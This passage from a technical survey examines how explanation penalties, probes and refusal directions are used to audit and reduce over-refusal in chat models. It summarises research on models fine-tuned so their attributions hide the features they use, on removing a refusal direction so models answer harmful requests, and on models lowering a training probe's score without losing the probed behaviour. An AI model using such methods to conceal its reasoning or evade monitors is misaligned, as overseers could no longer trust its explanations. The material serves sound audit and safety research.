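Between the first row and the last, the penalty shrinks by a factor of about 200,000, while the effect of the word grows by almost a third. Training could also lower the penalty by making the step smaller, as the developer wants, but that would worsen the fit to training data in which the cue goes with refusal. A steeper step slightly improves that fit. From $k=4$ upwards, the ordinary loss and the penalty both push $k$ higher.

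A penalty can change a real network and not only its explanation. Ross and colleagues' digit classifier, for example, recovered its accuracy on images where the gray square was random, so the penalty must have changed which features the classifier used.

Integrated gradients from $c=0$ to $c=1$ and an occlusion penalty would both reveal the full effect in the table, but both depend on the point of comparison. If training always replaces "blow up" with "inflate", the occlusion penalty is also zero for a model that refuses both. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, add that common stand-ins for a missing word, such as zero vectors and random tokens, are unlike anything the model saw in training, so its response to them may reveal little about the word. A check on a penalty should therefore use several real replacement words, including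 some that the penalty did not use.

### Models trained to give misleading explanations

Researchers have produced this failure on purpose. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three image classifiers with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\mathcal{L}_F$ is a penalty on the model's heat map. An explanation penalty has the same form. One version punished attribution to the pixels that had scored highest in the original model, which is close to what Harkare and colleagues did with tokens in the hope of getting a better model. With Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method for images, it met the researchers' threshold for a successful change on 96% to 99.9% of 10,000 test images. Across all versions, the share of images that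 the models classified correctly fell by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points.

The researchers then deleted pixels to see which ones an altered model used. Deleting the pixels that the original heat map ranked highest hurt the altered model about as much as it hurt the original model. Deleting the pixels that the new heat map ranked highest did less damage than deleting random pixels. This removal test was enough to show that the altered model still used much the same parts of the image.

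Heo and colleagues started with a classifier on income data that gave high attribution to race and sex. They fine-tuned it with a mask that set the desired attribution of those two features to zero. The resulting classifier had essentially the same accuracy, but its explanations no longer showed race or sex. A developer who sincerely wanted to remove the bias would mark the same two features and could write the same loss.

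Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, used a different method to make gradient-based explanations of BERT misleading. They trained a small second network to have large gradients on a chosen word and nearly uniform outputs, then merged its weights with those of a working classifier. The merged model's predictions matched the original's on 99% of movie-review sentences. The first word had the highest gradient attribution in 8.3% of sentences before the merger and 99.5% after it. With integrated gradients, that share rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%.

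That resistance weakened when, before the merger, they penalized the gradients of all the original classifier's input words. After the merger, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of sentences, but in only 5.6% on a second task. The penalty step matters more for honest developers than the merger does, because it is an ordinary explanation penalty applied to every word. The first word's share of all gradient attribution rose from 68% to 91%, which suggests that the penalty had shrunk the original classifier's gradients. Yet accuracy stayed within 0.3 points, so the model must still have been using the other words. The penalty used the gradient of the loss, which also shrinks when a model becomes more confident.

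When Wang and colleagues, in the same study, tried to train misleading gradients directly into a language model without a second network, accuracy dropped noticeably in preliminary experiments. This is somewhat reassuring, because accidental deception of this kind may therefore be harder to produce in text models than in Heo and colleagues' image models.

Even a penalty that changes the model itself has its largest effect on the explanation method used in training. Friedrich and colleagues measured how much attribution fell on the gray squares in their digit images. Ross and colleagues' penalty cut the score from 23.1% to 0.0% with input gradients, which the penalty uses, but only from 38.7% to 13.3% with Grad-CAM and from 59.8% to 32.1% with LIME. The penalized model was right on 98.8% of the test images, the same as a model trained on digits without squares, so the remaining LIME score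 did not mean that it still relied heavily on the squares.

The skin photographs are harder to judge because the penalty halved the input-gradient score on the colored patches, from 33.2% to 16.6%, but lowered the LIME score only from 63.6% to 58.9% and did not improve accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues take the lower scores as proof that the penalties are useful. A better test would be to paste patches onto clean photographs and count how many diagnoses change.

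### Cues that the user does not suspect

Those tests all start from a known cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations would reveal a cue to someone who didn't already know what it was. They trained classifiers on X-rays and dog photographs after adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class. A model counted as relying on the cue if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

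In their user study, 200 people saw a dog classifier's predictions, usually with an explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend deploying it. Among people who had not been warned about possible spurious cues, the median rating for a model that relied on a spurious cue was 4 with no explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, the median rating was 2 only for those who used TCAV, a method that tests for a concept the user names in advance.

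Adebayo and colleagues also found that normal models' heat maps often highlighted the tag when it was present, even though it had little effect on the models' predictions. A word that is still highlighted after training is therefore weak evidence that a penalty failed.

Their numerical evidence about unknown cues is less clear. They compared maps from models trained with and without the planted tag, using images that did not contain it, and concluded that the maps would not reveal the cue. But for three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak by the scale they use. The maps did differ, but the comparison doesn't show whether the cue caused the difference, since maps from two normal models with different starting weights might differ just as much.

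Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied with a different test in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their explanations. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time when given heat maps from models it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. So the maps contain information about the cue, but Cardozo and colleagues say that people often can't see it. The classifier had also learned from 70 models trained on the cue it was looking for, an advantage no auditor has.

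### Does the right mask matter?

A penalty can also improve the model's behavior for reasons unrelated to the mask. The best-known case comes from visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image. These models often ignore the image and give the most common answer for that type of question. Two methods, HINT and SCR, try to prevent this by training the model to be more sensitive to the image regions that people consider relevant.

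In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with the wrong image regions. The common answers in their dataset differ between training and test questions. The ordinary model scored 40.1% on the test questions.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Based on human annotations | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
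| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changed on each pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Every version gained about eight points or more, and the choice of regions made no detectable difference. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the methods worked by making the model fit the training data less well, which weakened its habit of giving common answers. Accuracy on the training questions did fall, from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. They then tried a penalty that used no regions. It lowered the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, on 1% of the training data, and the model reached 48.9%.

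Refusal training could go wrong in the same way. A penalty on random words might reduce over-refusal by making the model less likely to refuse anything. The developer would see a lower penalty and fewer refused balloon questions, and could easily attribute the improvement to the mask. The only sign of trouble would be that the model also answered more harmful requests.

Later work shows that a good mask can matter. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined four training objectives, including one that penalizes attribution to irrelevant objects and one that trains the model to answer with irrelevant objects hidden. On synthetic images with exact annotations, accuracy on shifted test questions was 36.8% for the ordinary model, 43.8% with the right masks and 33.3% with random ones. Because random masks lowered accuracy, a general weakening effect can't explain the gain from the right masks.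 It may still explain part of the gain from individual objectives, since hiding irrelevant objects raised accuracy by 4.1 points on its own and hiding random ones raised it by 2.3.

The "right" masks in the earlier experiments may also have been flawed. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) found that, in another widely used dataset, only 30% of training questions came with all the visual information needed to answer them. For the other questions, the software that turns images into lists of objects had missed or misidentified some of that information. The usual method of marking relevant objects, which goes by their position, selected an average of 5.4 objects per question, and fewer than half of those were relevant.

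Reich and Schultz then added the missing information to the training data and marked only the correct objects. On shifted questions that the model had enough information to answer, the VisFIS method improved accuracy by 6.3 points over ordinary training on the same data, compared with 1.7 points with the original data and marks. A tie between human and random masks can therefore mean either that the human masks were poor or that masks don't matter. For refusals, this is another reason to mark only words that have passed a deletion test.

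Friedrich and colleagues ran a similar control on the digits with gray squares. With correct masks, Ross and colleagues' penalty raised accuracy by 19.9 points and another penalty, CDEP, raised it by 18.2. The two differed clearly only with arbitrary masks, where Ross and colleagues' penalty gained 3.3 points and CDEP gained 17.8.

Scores for the quality of a model's reasons cannot replace testing the model on new data. Ying and colleagues collected several such scores, including how little a model's answers changed when irrelevant objects changed. Ordinary test accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on shifted questions, and adding the scores did not improve the prediction (0.852).

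For text, *ER-Test* (2022) describes three ways to evaluate explanation penalties beyond the training distribution: unseen datasets, contrast sets and functional tests. Contrast sets contain examples with small edits that usually change the correct answer, like XSTest's minimal pairs. Functional tests use simple examples to check one ability at a time. Most earlier studies tested only on data like the training data, and the few that went further covered a narrow range of changes.

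### A random mask that removed too little

Random controls are still easy to get wrong. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated questions. Their training data was 6,849 medical questions with fluent but incorrect advice. They scored each token of the advice by how much an earlier fine-tuning run had raised its log-probability:

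$$s_i = \log p_{\text{after}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log p_{\text{before}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

They then fine-tuned a fresh model on the same text but switched off the loss for the 40% of tokens with the highest scores. In the control, they switched off the loss for a random 40% of tokens. A judge model rated each model's answers to eight non-medical questions, and the table gives the percentage rated as misaligned.

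| Training | Llama, 1B | Qwen, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| Random 40% switched off | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Highest-scoring 40% switched off | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The two masks did not remove the same amount of training, so the difference between their results is not decisive. Tokens with high scores tended to be ones the original model predicted poorly (the correlation was 0.68), and those tokens have a high loss. Suppose four tokens in ten have a loss of 3 each and the other six have a loss of 0.5 each. Masking the four high-loss tokens removes 12 of the total loss of 15, or 80%, while masking four at random removes 40% on average.

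The model trained without the high-scoring tokens may therefore have avoided misalignment partly because it learned less of everything. It did end up close to the untouched model, with a coherence score of 87.4 compared with 87.9. Masud and Parvez note that the mask hurt its predictions of medical words much less than those of words expressing certainty, such as "completely" and "safe". But most medical words were not among the masked tokens, which partly explains the difference. They acknowledge the mismatch and leave to future work a better control that would replace each high-scoring token with a random one that was about equally hard to predict. They also ran each condition only once, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

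A random-mask control for a refusal penalty has a similar weakness. If replacing the cue changes the refusal score $F$ by 3 and replacing a random word changes it by 0.3, the squared penalties are 9 and 0.09. With the same $\lambda$, the control starts with a penalty a hundred times smaller, so it would probably leave the model almost unchanged, and the real mask would look more effective by comparison.

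### Testing a penalized refusal model

The published controls suggest a protocol for refusals, though the studies above tested only parts of it, and on other tasks. The developer trains three versions of the model from the same starting point on the same data: one with no penalty, one with the penalty on the marked words, and one with the penalty on random words. Each version needs several training runs because results with these penalties vary a lot.

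In the random-mask control, the random words should match the marked ones in frequency and part of speech. The developer then raises $\lambda$ for the random mask until, at least early in training, its penalty changes the weights about as much per step as the real one does. Reporting the final training loss of all three versions also helps, since a large difference would mean that the interventions were still unequal. Another control, similar in spirit to Shrestha and colleagues' penalty without regions, takes less compute. The developer takes the version trained with no penalty and lowers the probability of refusal openings until it answers as many harmful prompts as the penalized version. If it then refuses no more harmless prompts than the penalized version, the penalty did no better than a lower refusal threshold.

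**Removal and swap tests.** The developer repeats the earlier deletion and insertion tests on the cue, using replacement words that the penalty never used, and makes the same replacements in harmful prompts. The model should still refuse harmful prompts when the cue is removed, and should answer harmless prompts that contain the cue. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) uses a similar two-sided test for images, in which a model passes only if its answer stays the same when it is given just the relevant objects and changes when it is given just the irrelevant ones. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 30% to 20%, at the 5% significance level, requires about 290 prompts per model version. Fewer are needed if every version gets the same prompts.

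**A second attribution method** should not be closely related to the one used in training. When Heo and colleagues altered one model's layer-wise relevance propagation maps, its plain gradient maps also changed on 81% of images. Altering the same model's Grad-CAM maps changed its layer-wise relevance propagation maps on less than 1%. After a gradient penalty, Shapley values are a better choice than another gradient method. If they still highlight the cue, the removal and swap tests show whether it affects the model's decisions.

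The results can then be read together:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Attribution to the cue falls, but its effect on refusals doesn't | The penalty changed only the explanation |
| Over-refusal falls equally with marked and random words | The penalty made refusals less likely in general, or the marks were poor |
| The effect of the cue falls, but over-refusal on new prompts doesn't | The model uses a substitute cue |
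| The effect of the cue and over-refusal both fall, more than with random words, and harmful prompts are still refused | The penalty worked as intended |

**Substitute cues.** Removal and swap tests on the marked word cannot find these. Return to the linear model from the discussion of explanation penalties, where an unpenalized cue had a weight of 0.70, and suppose that two cues always occur together in the training data. The ordinary loss then depends only on the sum of their weights:

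$$w_1 + w_2 = 0.70.$$

If the developer penalizes only the first cue, training can set $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 0.70$ without raising the loss. The penalty is then zero, and replacing the first cue has no effect. But a harmless prompt that contains both cues still scores $+0.33$, as before, and the model refuses it.

The remedy is to collect the harmless prompts that the penalized model still refuses and repeat the whole search on them, from word counts to deletion tests. These prompts should come from a source that wasn't used to choose the mask.

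Finding no spurious cue is reassuring only if the search would have detected one that was there. One way to test this is with Adebayo and colleagues' design. Someone other than the auditor pairs a harmless phrase with refusals in a copy of the training data, confirms that a model trained on that copy reacts to the phrase, and gives the model to the auditor without naming the phrase. If the auditor misses it, the same search could have missed a real cue.

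## Reading and penalizing internal signals with probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the prompt, such as harmfulness, from the activations the model computes between prompt and answer. An auditor can use a probe to check whether a model that refuses the balloon question has internally represented it as harmless. A developer can also add a probe's score to the training loss. Both uses fail if the probe has learned the wording of harmful prompts instead of the harm, and probes learn spurious cues as easily as chat models do.

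### Training a probe

The standard probe is a logistic regression on one activation vector:

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(w\cdot h_{l,t}(x)+b\big).$$

Here $h_{l,t}(x)$ is the activation vector for prompt $x$ at layer $l$ and token $t$, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The auditor runs each labeled prompt through the model, saves the vector, and fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is close to 1 for harmful prompts and close to 0 for harmless ones. The model itself does not change. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found that 100 labeled prompts of each kind were enough to fit a direction like $w$ in 12 models. Some probes take sparse features as input instead of raw activations.

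A probe's accuracy depends on which layer and tokens it reads. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) compared these choices for probes that detect false statements, using seven sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the model. With 100 labeled examples, reading only the last token worked best, but with 10,000, learning a weighting of the last 64 tokens worked better. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network didn't help. The best settings for detecting harmfulness may be different, so an auditor should try several layers and choose between them on separate prompts.

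The choice of labels matters more. Labeling prompts by whether they are harmful produces a harmfulness probe, labeling them by whether the model refused produces a refusal probe, and labeling them by whether they contain a certain word produces a cue probe. If the harmful prompts in the dataset are exactly the ones the model refuses and exactly the ones that contain the word, all three sets of labels are the same, and so are the three probes.

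For example, suppose that harm adds 1 to the first number in a two-number activation vector, and that the cue adds 2 to the second. A simple probe subtracts the average harmless vector from the average harmful vector, and scores each prompt by its dot product with that difference. The difference is $(1,2)$ if every harmful training prompt contains the cue and no harmless one does, but $(1,0)$ if both groups contain the cue equally often.

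| Prompt | Vector | Score, cue only in harmful prompts | Score, cue in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with cue | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless, no cue | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, with cue | (0, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| Harmful, no cue | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| *Threshold* | | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The probe trained on unmatched prompts gets the first two rows right and the other two wrong. Its dataset contains only the kinds of prompt in the first two rows. The activations contained a clean signal for harm, but the probe could fit its training data without isolating it.

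### Information that the model may not use

A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can predict the label from the activations, but not that the model uses this information. For example, a cue probe for "balloon" would almost certainly work on any capable chat model, including one that ignores the word when deciding whether to refuse.

Many different directions can separate the same two groups of examples, so a probe's weights don't identify one particular mechanism. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz trained ten toxicity probes on the same layer of one model, each with a different sample of 500 examples. The cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors averaged only 0.25, where 1 means the same direction.

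To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and see whether the answers change.

### The refusal direction

The best-known experiment of this kind concerns the refusal direction, the difference between average activations on refused and on answered prompts:

$$r_l = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{R}} h_l(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{N}} h_l(x).$$

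$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of refused prompts and $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of answered ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that adding this vector to a chat model's activations made the model refuse harmless instructions. Removing the activations' component along the vector, at every layer and token, made models answer harmful instructions that they would normally refuse. The direction therefore affects the model's behavior, which a probe's accuracy alone could not show.

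The difference in means may still contain spurious cues. Many researchers compute it from harmful and harmless prompts instead of refused and answered ones, and often take the two groups from different datasets. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and 450 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The two groups differ in topic and phrasing as well as in harm, and the difference in means includes all three, as in the table above. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) takes refused and answered prompts from a single dataset, which should reduce the problem.

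Refusal also involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found whole families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but steering a model along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. A developer who weakens the refusal direction should therefore expect fewer refusals of both harmless and harmful prompts, roughly as if the threshold for refusing had been raised.

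### Refused, but represented as harmless

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's representation of harm is the same as its decision to refuse. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template that follows it. They had noticed that chat models refused far fewer harmful instructions without the template tokens that follow the instruction, which suggests that the decision to refuse forms at those tokens.

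Zhao and colleagues formed two clusters from prompts that the models handled correctly, one of refused harmful prompts and one of answered harmless prompts. They then checked which cluster the models' mistakes were closer to. At the end of the instruction, wrongly refused harmless prompts were closer to the harmless cluster, and wrongly answered harmful prompts were closer to the harmful one. At the end of the template, the activations grouped prompts by whether the model would refuse them. The researchers also tried neighboring tokens, but only the activations at the end of the instruction sorted both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in all the models they tested.

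Alarming words do not explain the clustering well. Wrongly refused prompts tend to contain such words, so if those words determined the clusters, these prompts would probably have been grouped with the harmful ones.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping at the end of the template is harder to interpret. The activations there may still represent harm, and the model may have misjudged those prompts. To separate the two explanations, they added a question to harmless instructions about whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

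The result for harmfulness is convincing, because a push towards refusal would not make a model reply "Certainly". The result for refusal is weaker because "No" is a typical refusal word, so a direction that makes refusal words more likely would keep the answer at "No" regardless of how it affected the model's judgment of harm.

*HARC* (2026) extracts the two directions at the same two places and also treats them as separable. It fine-tunes models to couple them, mainly to make refusal harder for attacks to suppress. In principle, tying refusal more closely to the harmfulness signal could also reduce over-refusal.

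An auditor can use the separation to sort over-refusals by cause. If the model represents a refused prompt as harmless, the refusal comes from something else, such as a stock phrase or the template. The auditor can look for that cue with deletion tests, and weakening its link to refusal may be enough to stop the refusal. If the model represents the prompt as harmful, it probably needs examples of similar requests that are harmless. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, so a harmfulness probe trained on questions about weapons may be unreliable for questions about fraud.

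They turned the cluster comparison into a classifier called Latent Guard. When attackers used persuasion to get harmful requests past Qwen2, Latent Guard classified 75% of the prompts correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model.

### Probes that learned the wording

Sorting refusals this way works only if the probe detects harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the usual method on seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a classifier on the last token's activations at the last layer, using harmful prompts from one dataset and ordinary instructions or questions from another. The table gives the range of accuracy across models and datasets, though some tests covered only three of the models.

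| Test prompts | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| New prompts from the training datasets | above 98% |
| Harmless instructions from a new dataset | 79–95% |
| Harmful prompts from HarmBench | 0–31% |
| Harmful prompts from AdvBench | 0–43% |
| Harmful prompts made harmless, wording kept | 8–37% |
| The same harmless prompts, paraphrased | 83–100% |
| Safe prompts from XSTest | 20–60% |

The probes used on the new datasets were trained on Alpaca and one collection of harmful prompts, and they classified most harmful prompts from other sources as harmless. Larger models didn't help. With the same training data, the probe classified 29% of HarmBench prompts as harmful in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 13% in the 70-billion-parameter version.

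The high accuracy on familiar data doesn't show whether activations add anything beyond word counts. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100% on the same task, and mostly above 95%.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o sanitize the harmful prompts, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these as harmful. Most of these false alarms disappeared when GPT-4o paraphrased the sanitized prompts to change how the instructions were phrased. The probes also classified 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts as harmful. The researchers conclude that the probes had learned both instruction phrasing and trigger words.

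The results on the sanitized prompts and XSTest are good evidence for this. The recovery after paraphrasing is less clear evidence because the test covered only harmless prompts, so a probe that classified anything in GPT-4o's style as harmless would also have done well.

When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the same models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time on two harmless and two harmful datasets. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the models understand harm and the probes fail to detect that understanding. But they asked about the original prompts, where alarming words are also a strong hint. The sanitized prompts would have been a better test.

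They also say that probes inherently learn superficial patterns. They got similar results when they changed the layer and the type of classifier, and when they compared models before and after instruction tuning. But they kept training on harmful prompts from one source and harmless prompts from another. This is the first case in the two-number example, where the probe fails even though the activations contain the information it needs. The experiments are strong evidence against training probes this way, but much weaker evidence about what activations contain.

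Accuracy also depends on the threshold. A probe can rank new harmful prompts above harmless ones and still score nearly all the harmful ones below the cutoff it learned from other data. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) trained probes on several datasets and tested them on a held-out dataset. For a Llama model, the AUROC was 81% on HarmBench and 98% on AdvBench. Adding a question about the user's intent to the end of each prompt raised the HarmBench AUROC to 91%. These probes ranked most new harmful prompts above harmless ones, but the harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources, so differences in wording may have contributed.

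### Probes trained on minimal pairs

Wu and Wei ran the largest test with matched prompts. They collected harmful requests from 31 public sources and had Anthropic's model Claude rewrite each one and write a harmless version that kept as many of the same words as possible. In one pair, "tell me which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes at home" becomes harmless when "stage money" replaces "twenty pound". The median pair differs by seven words. A program tracked words that kept appearing only in harmful prompts or only in harmless ones, and later pairs used those words in the other kind.

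The researchers then measured how many labeled prompts a probe needed to reach a given AUROC on new pairs. In their jailbreak test, the two prompts in each pair share either the same surrounding text, designed to get past a model's refusals, or the same encoding.

| Task and target AUROC | 3B | 7B | 14B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, 0.90 | 1,400 | 920 | 460 | 120 |
| Plain requests, 0.95 | 28,000 | 19,000 | 5,500 | 790 |
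| Jailbreaks, 0.90 | not reached | not reached | 96,000 | 20,000 |

Matched wording makes the task harder but still feasible. With the 7-billion-parameter model, 32 labels were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.90 on seven of 14 public safety datasets, while reaching it on the matched pairs took about 920. A word-count classifier scored between 0.70 and 1.00 on those public datasets, which helps explain why they were easier.

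These probes were larger than standard ones and read every layer at every token. The test pairs also came from the same writing process as the training pairs, and even after corrections, some words were more common in one type of prompt than the other. Of about 520,000 pairs, those with "never" only in the harmful prompt outnumbered those with it only in the harmless prompt by 7,377. An imbalance that small can't explain much of the accuracy, but subtler patterns in Claude's writing might.

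Results on prompts by different writers are less encouraging. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words, and the probes clearly beat a text classifier there. On OR-Bench, their AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

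Matched training data is therefore necessary but not sufficient. An auditor should build minimal pairs from the kinds of prompt under audit and check that the probe outperforms a word-count baseline on the same pairs. The auditor should also test the probe on both sanitized prompts and their harmful originals, because a probe that calls every prompt harmless would be right about all the sanitized ones. AUROC can hide failures at the threshold the auditor uses. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* describes a classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts when set to flag 1% of harmless ones.

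### Adding a probe's score to the loss

A probe penalty has a simple form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,p(h).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, and $p(h)$ is the probe's probability that the activations $h$ show the unwanted property. The probe's weights stay fixed while training changes the model to lower $p(h)$. Unlike a penalty on attributions, this penalty needs no second derivatives.

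Wehner and Fritz tried this on toxicity with Gemma-3-1B, a small open model without safety training. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 toxic online comments, with and without the penalty, and measured how often it replied toxically to 100 new toxic comments. In a second experiment, they used the probe only to choose training examples. The model wrote five replies to each comment. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, to make the reply with the lowest probe score more likely than the one with the highest. For comparison, they chose pairs with a text classifier that detects toxicity.

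The table gives the share of toxic replies and the AUROC of two kinds of probe after training. Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic. Held-out probes were trained before the fine-tuning but not used in it. Refitted probes were trained on the fine-tuned model's activations.

| Training | Toxic replies | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
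| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Preferences, text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences, one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences, ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The penalty made almost no difference. The fall from 38% to 35% is three replies out of 100 in a single training run, which could easily be chance. In a separate comparison, the researchers tried three ways of combining ten probes and raised $\lambda$ from 1 to 1,000. Toxicity was 40% without a penalty and stayed between 32% and 42% with one, showing no consistent trend.

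Choosing training answers with the probe worked better than using the probe as a term in the loss, but no better than choosing them with the text classifier. This suggests that, for refusals, a probe may be more useful for selecting training answers, though one small model and one run per method are not enough to settle it.

The earlier study on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, also used a probe for selection. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, put the probe inside a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. They subtracted the probe's score $S$ from the usual reward $R$:

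$$\hat{R}(t) = R(t) - \lambda\,S(t),$$

where $t$ is a prompt with its answer. They set $\lambda$ so that, among 32 answers to the same prompt, the probe term varied about three quarters as much as the reward.

They tested the new reward by having a language model comment on 300 poems. The user first told the model that they liked or disliked the poem. The model then wrote up to 32 comments, and the one with the highest reward was kept. Sycophancy shows up as a gap, with more positive comments on poems the user likes than on poems the user dislikes. With the ordinary reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, choosing from more comments widened this gap, but with the probe term added it narrowed the gap. With a smaller reward model, the ordinary reward already narrowed the gap, and the probe term narrowed it further.

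Papadatos and Freedman used the probe's score only to choose among the language model's answers. They did not train the model, so it could not adapt to the probe. Their study shows that the score can be used to pick out less sycophantic answers. Wehner and Fritz cite it as evidence about penalties during training, which are a much harder test.

Their account of building the probe is more useful for work on refusals. Their first dataset contained questions of opinion, and they counted every answer that agreed with the user as sycophantic. A probe trained on this data alone learned to penalize any agreement, even with a user who says the earth is round. They then added questions with a correct answer and labeled agreement as sycophantic only when both the user and the model were wrong. The final probe, trained on data from 398 examples in four datasets, was 94% accurate. The added questions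 gave the probe examples of agreement that was not sycophantic, just as harmless prompts that contain "kill" give a model examples of the word in requests it should not refuse.

### What to penalize in a refusal model

Toxicity and sycophancy are faults in the answer, so a developer wants less of both. A cue probe instead detects a feature of the prompt, such as the word "kill". Penalizing the probe's score would push the model to stop representing such words, even though it needs that information to judge the request.

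Training should reduce the cue's influence on refusal. The occlusion penalty proposed earlier could do this with the refusal score $F$ replaced by a refusal probe's score, read at the end of the chat template before $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. The model can still represent the cue, and the penalty grows only if the cue changes the refusal signal. This version appears to be untested. The original penalty is a better place to start, because $F$ measures refusal itself and doesn't depend on a probe having learned to detect it correctly.

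### Held-out and refitted probes

Models trained against a probe can learn to lower its score without losing the behavior the probe is meant to detect. A falling score is therefore not evidence that the penalty worked, and a developer who uses such a penalty should keep some probes out of training and refit others afterwards.

Before training, the developer fits several probes on separate sets of minimal pairs, uses some in the loss and sets the rest aside. After training, the developer runs the held-out probes on new pairs and then fits fresh probes, with new thresholds, to the updated model's activations. In the toxicity experiment, the single probe used in the fine-tuning loss had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 for such probes after ordinary fine-tuning. Refitted probes reached 0.973, so toxicity was as readable as before, but the probe used in training detected it slightly less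 well. Wehner and Fritz conclude that large sets of probes are mostly unnecessary when refitting is possible.

Refitting a probe is sensible after any large change to the model, even without a probe penalty. When *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* moved its probes to further-trained versions of the models, the share of harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts that the probes flagged rose from 29–42% to 38–68%.

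For a refusal model, a refitted harmfulness probe should separate minimal pairs at least as well as it did before the penalty. If it does worse, the penalty may have damaged information that the model needs to refuse correctly. A refitted cue probe will probably still find the cue, which is not a problem. The removal and swap tests check whether the cue still causes refusals, using the model's answers instead of a probe.

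## Auditing refusal with sparse features

A probe can only detect a property that someone has already labeled, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, which an auditor can search for ones that go with refusal, including ones that nobody suspected. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* gives the example of a prompt about hugging, where the feature with the most influence on refusal was one for sexual content. A deletion test might have shown that the word "hug" mattered, but not why it did.

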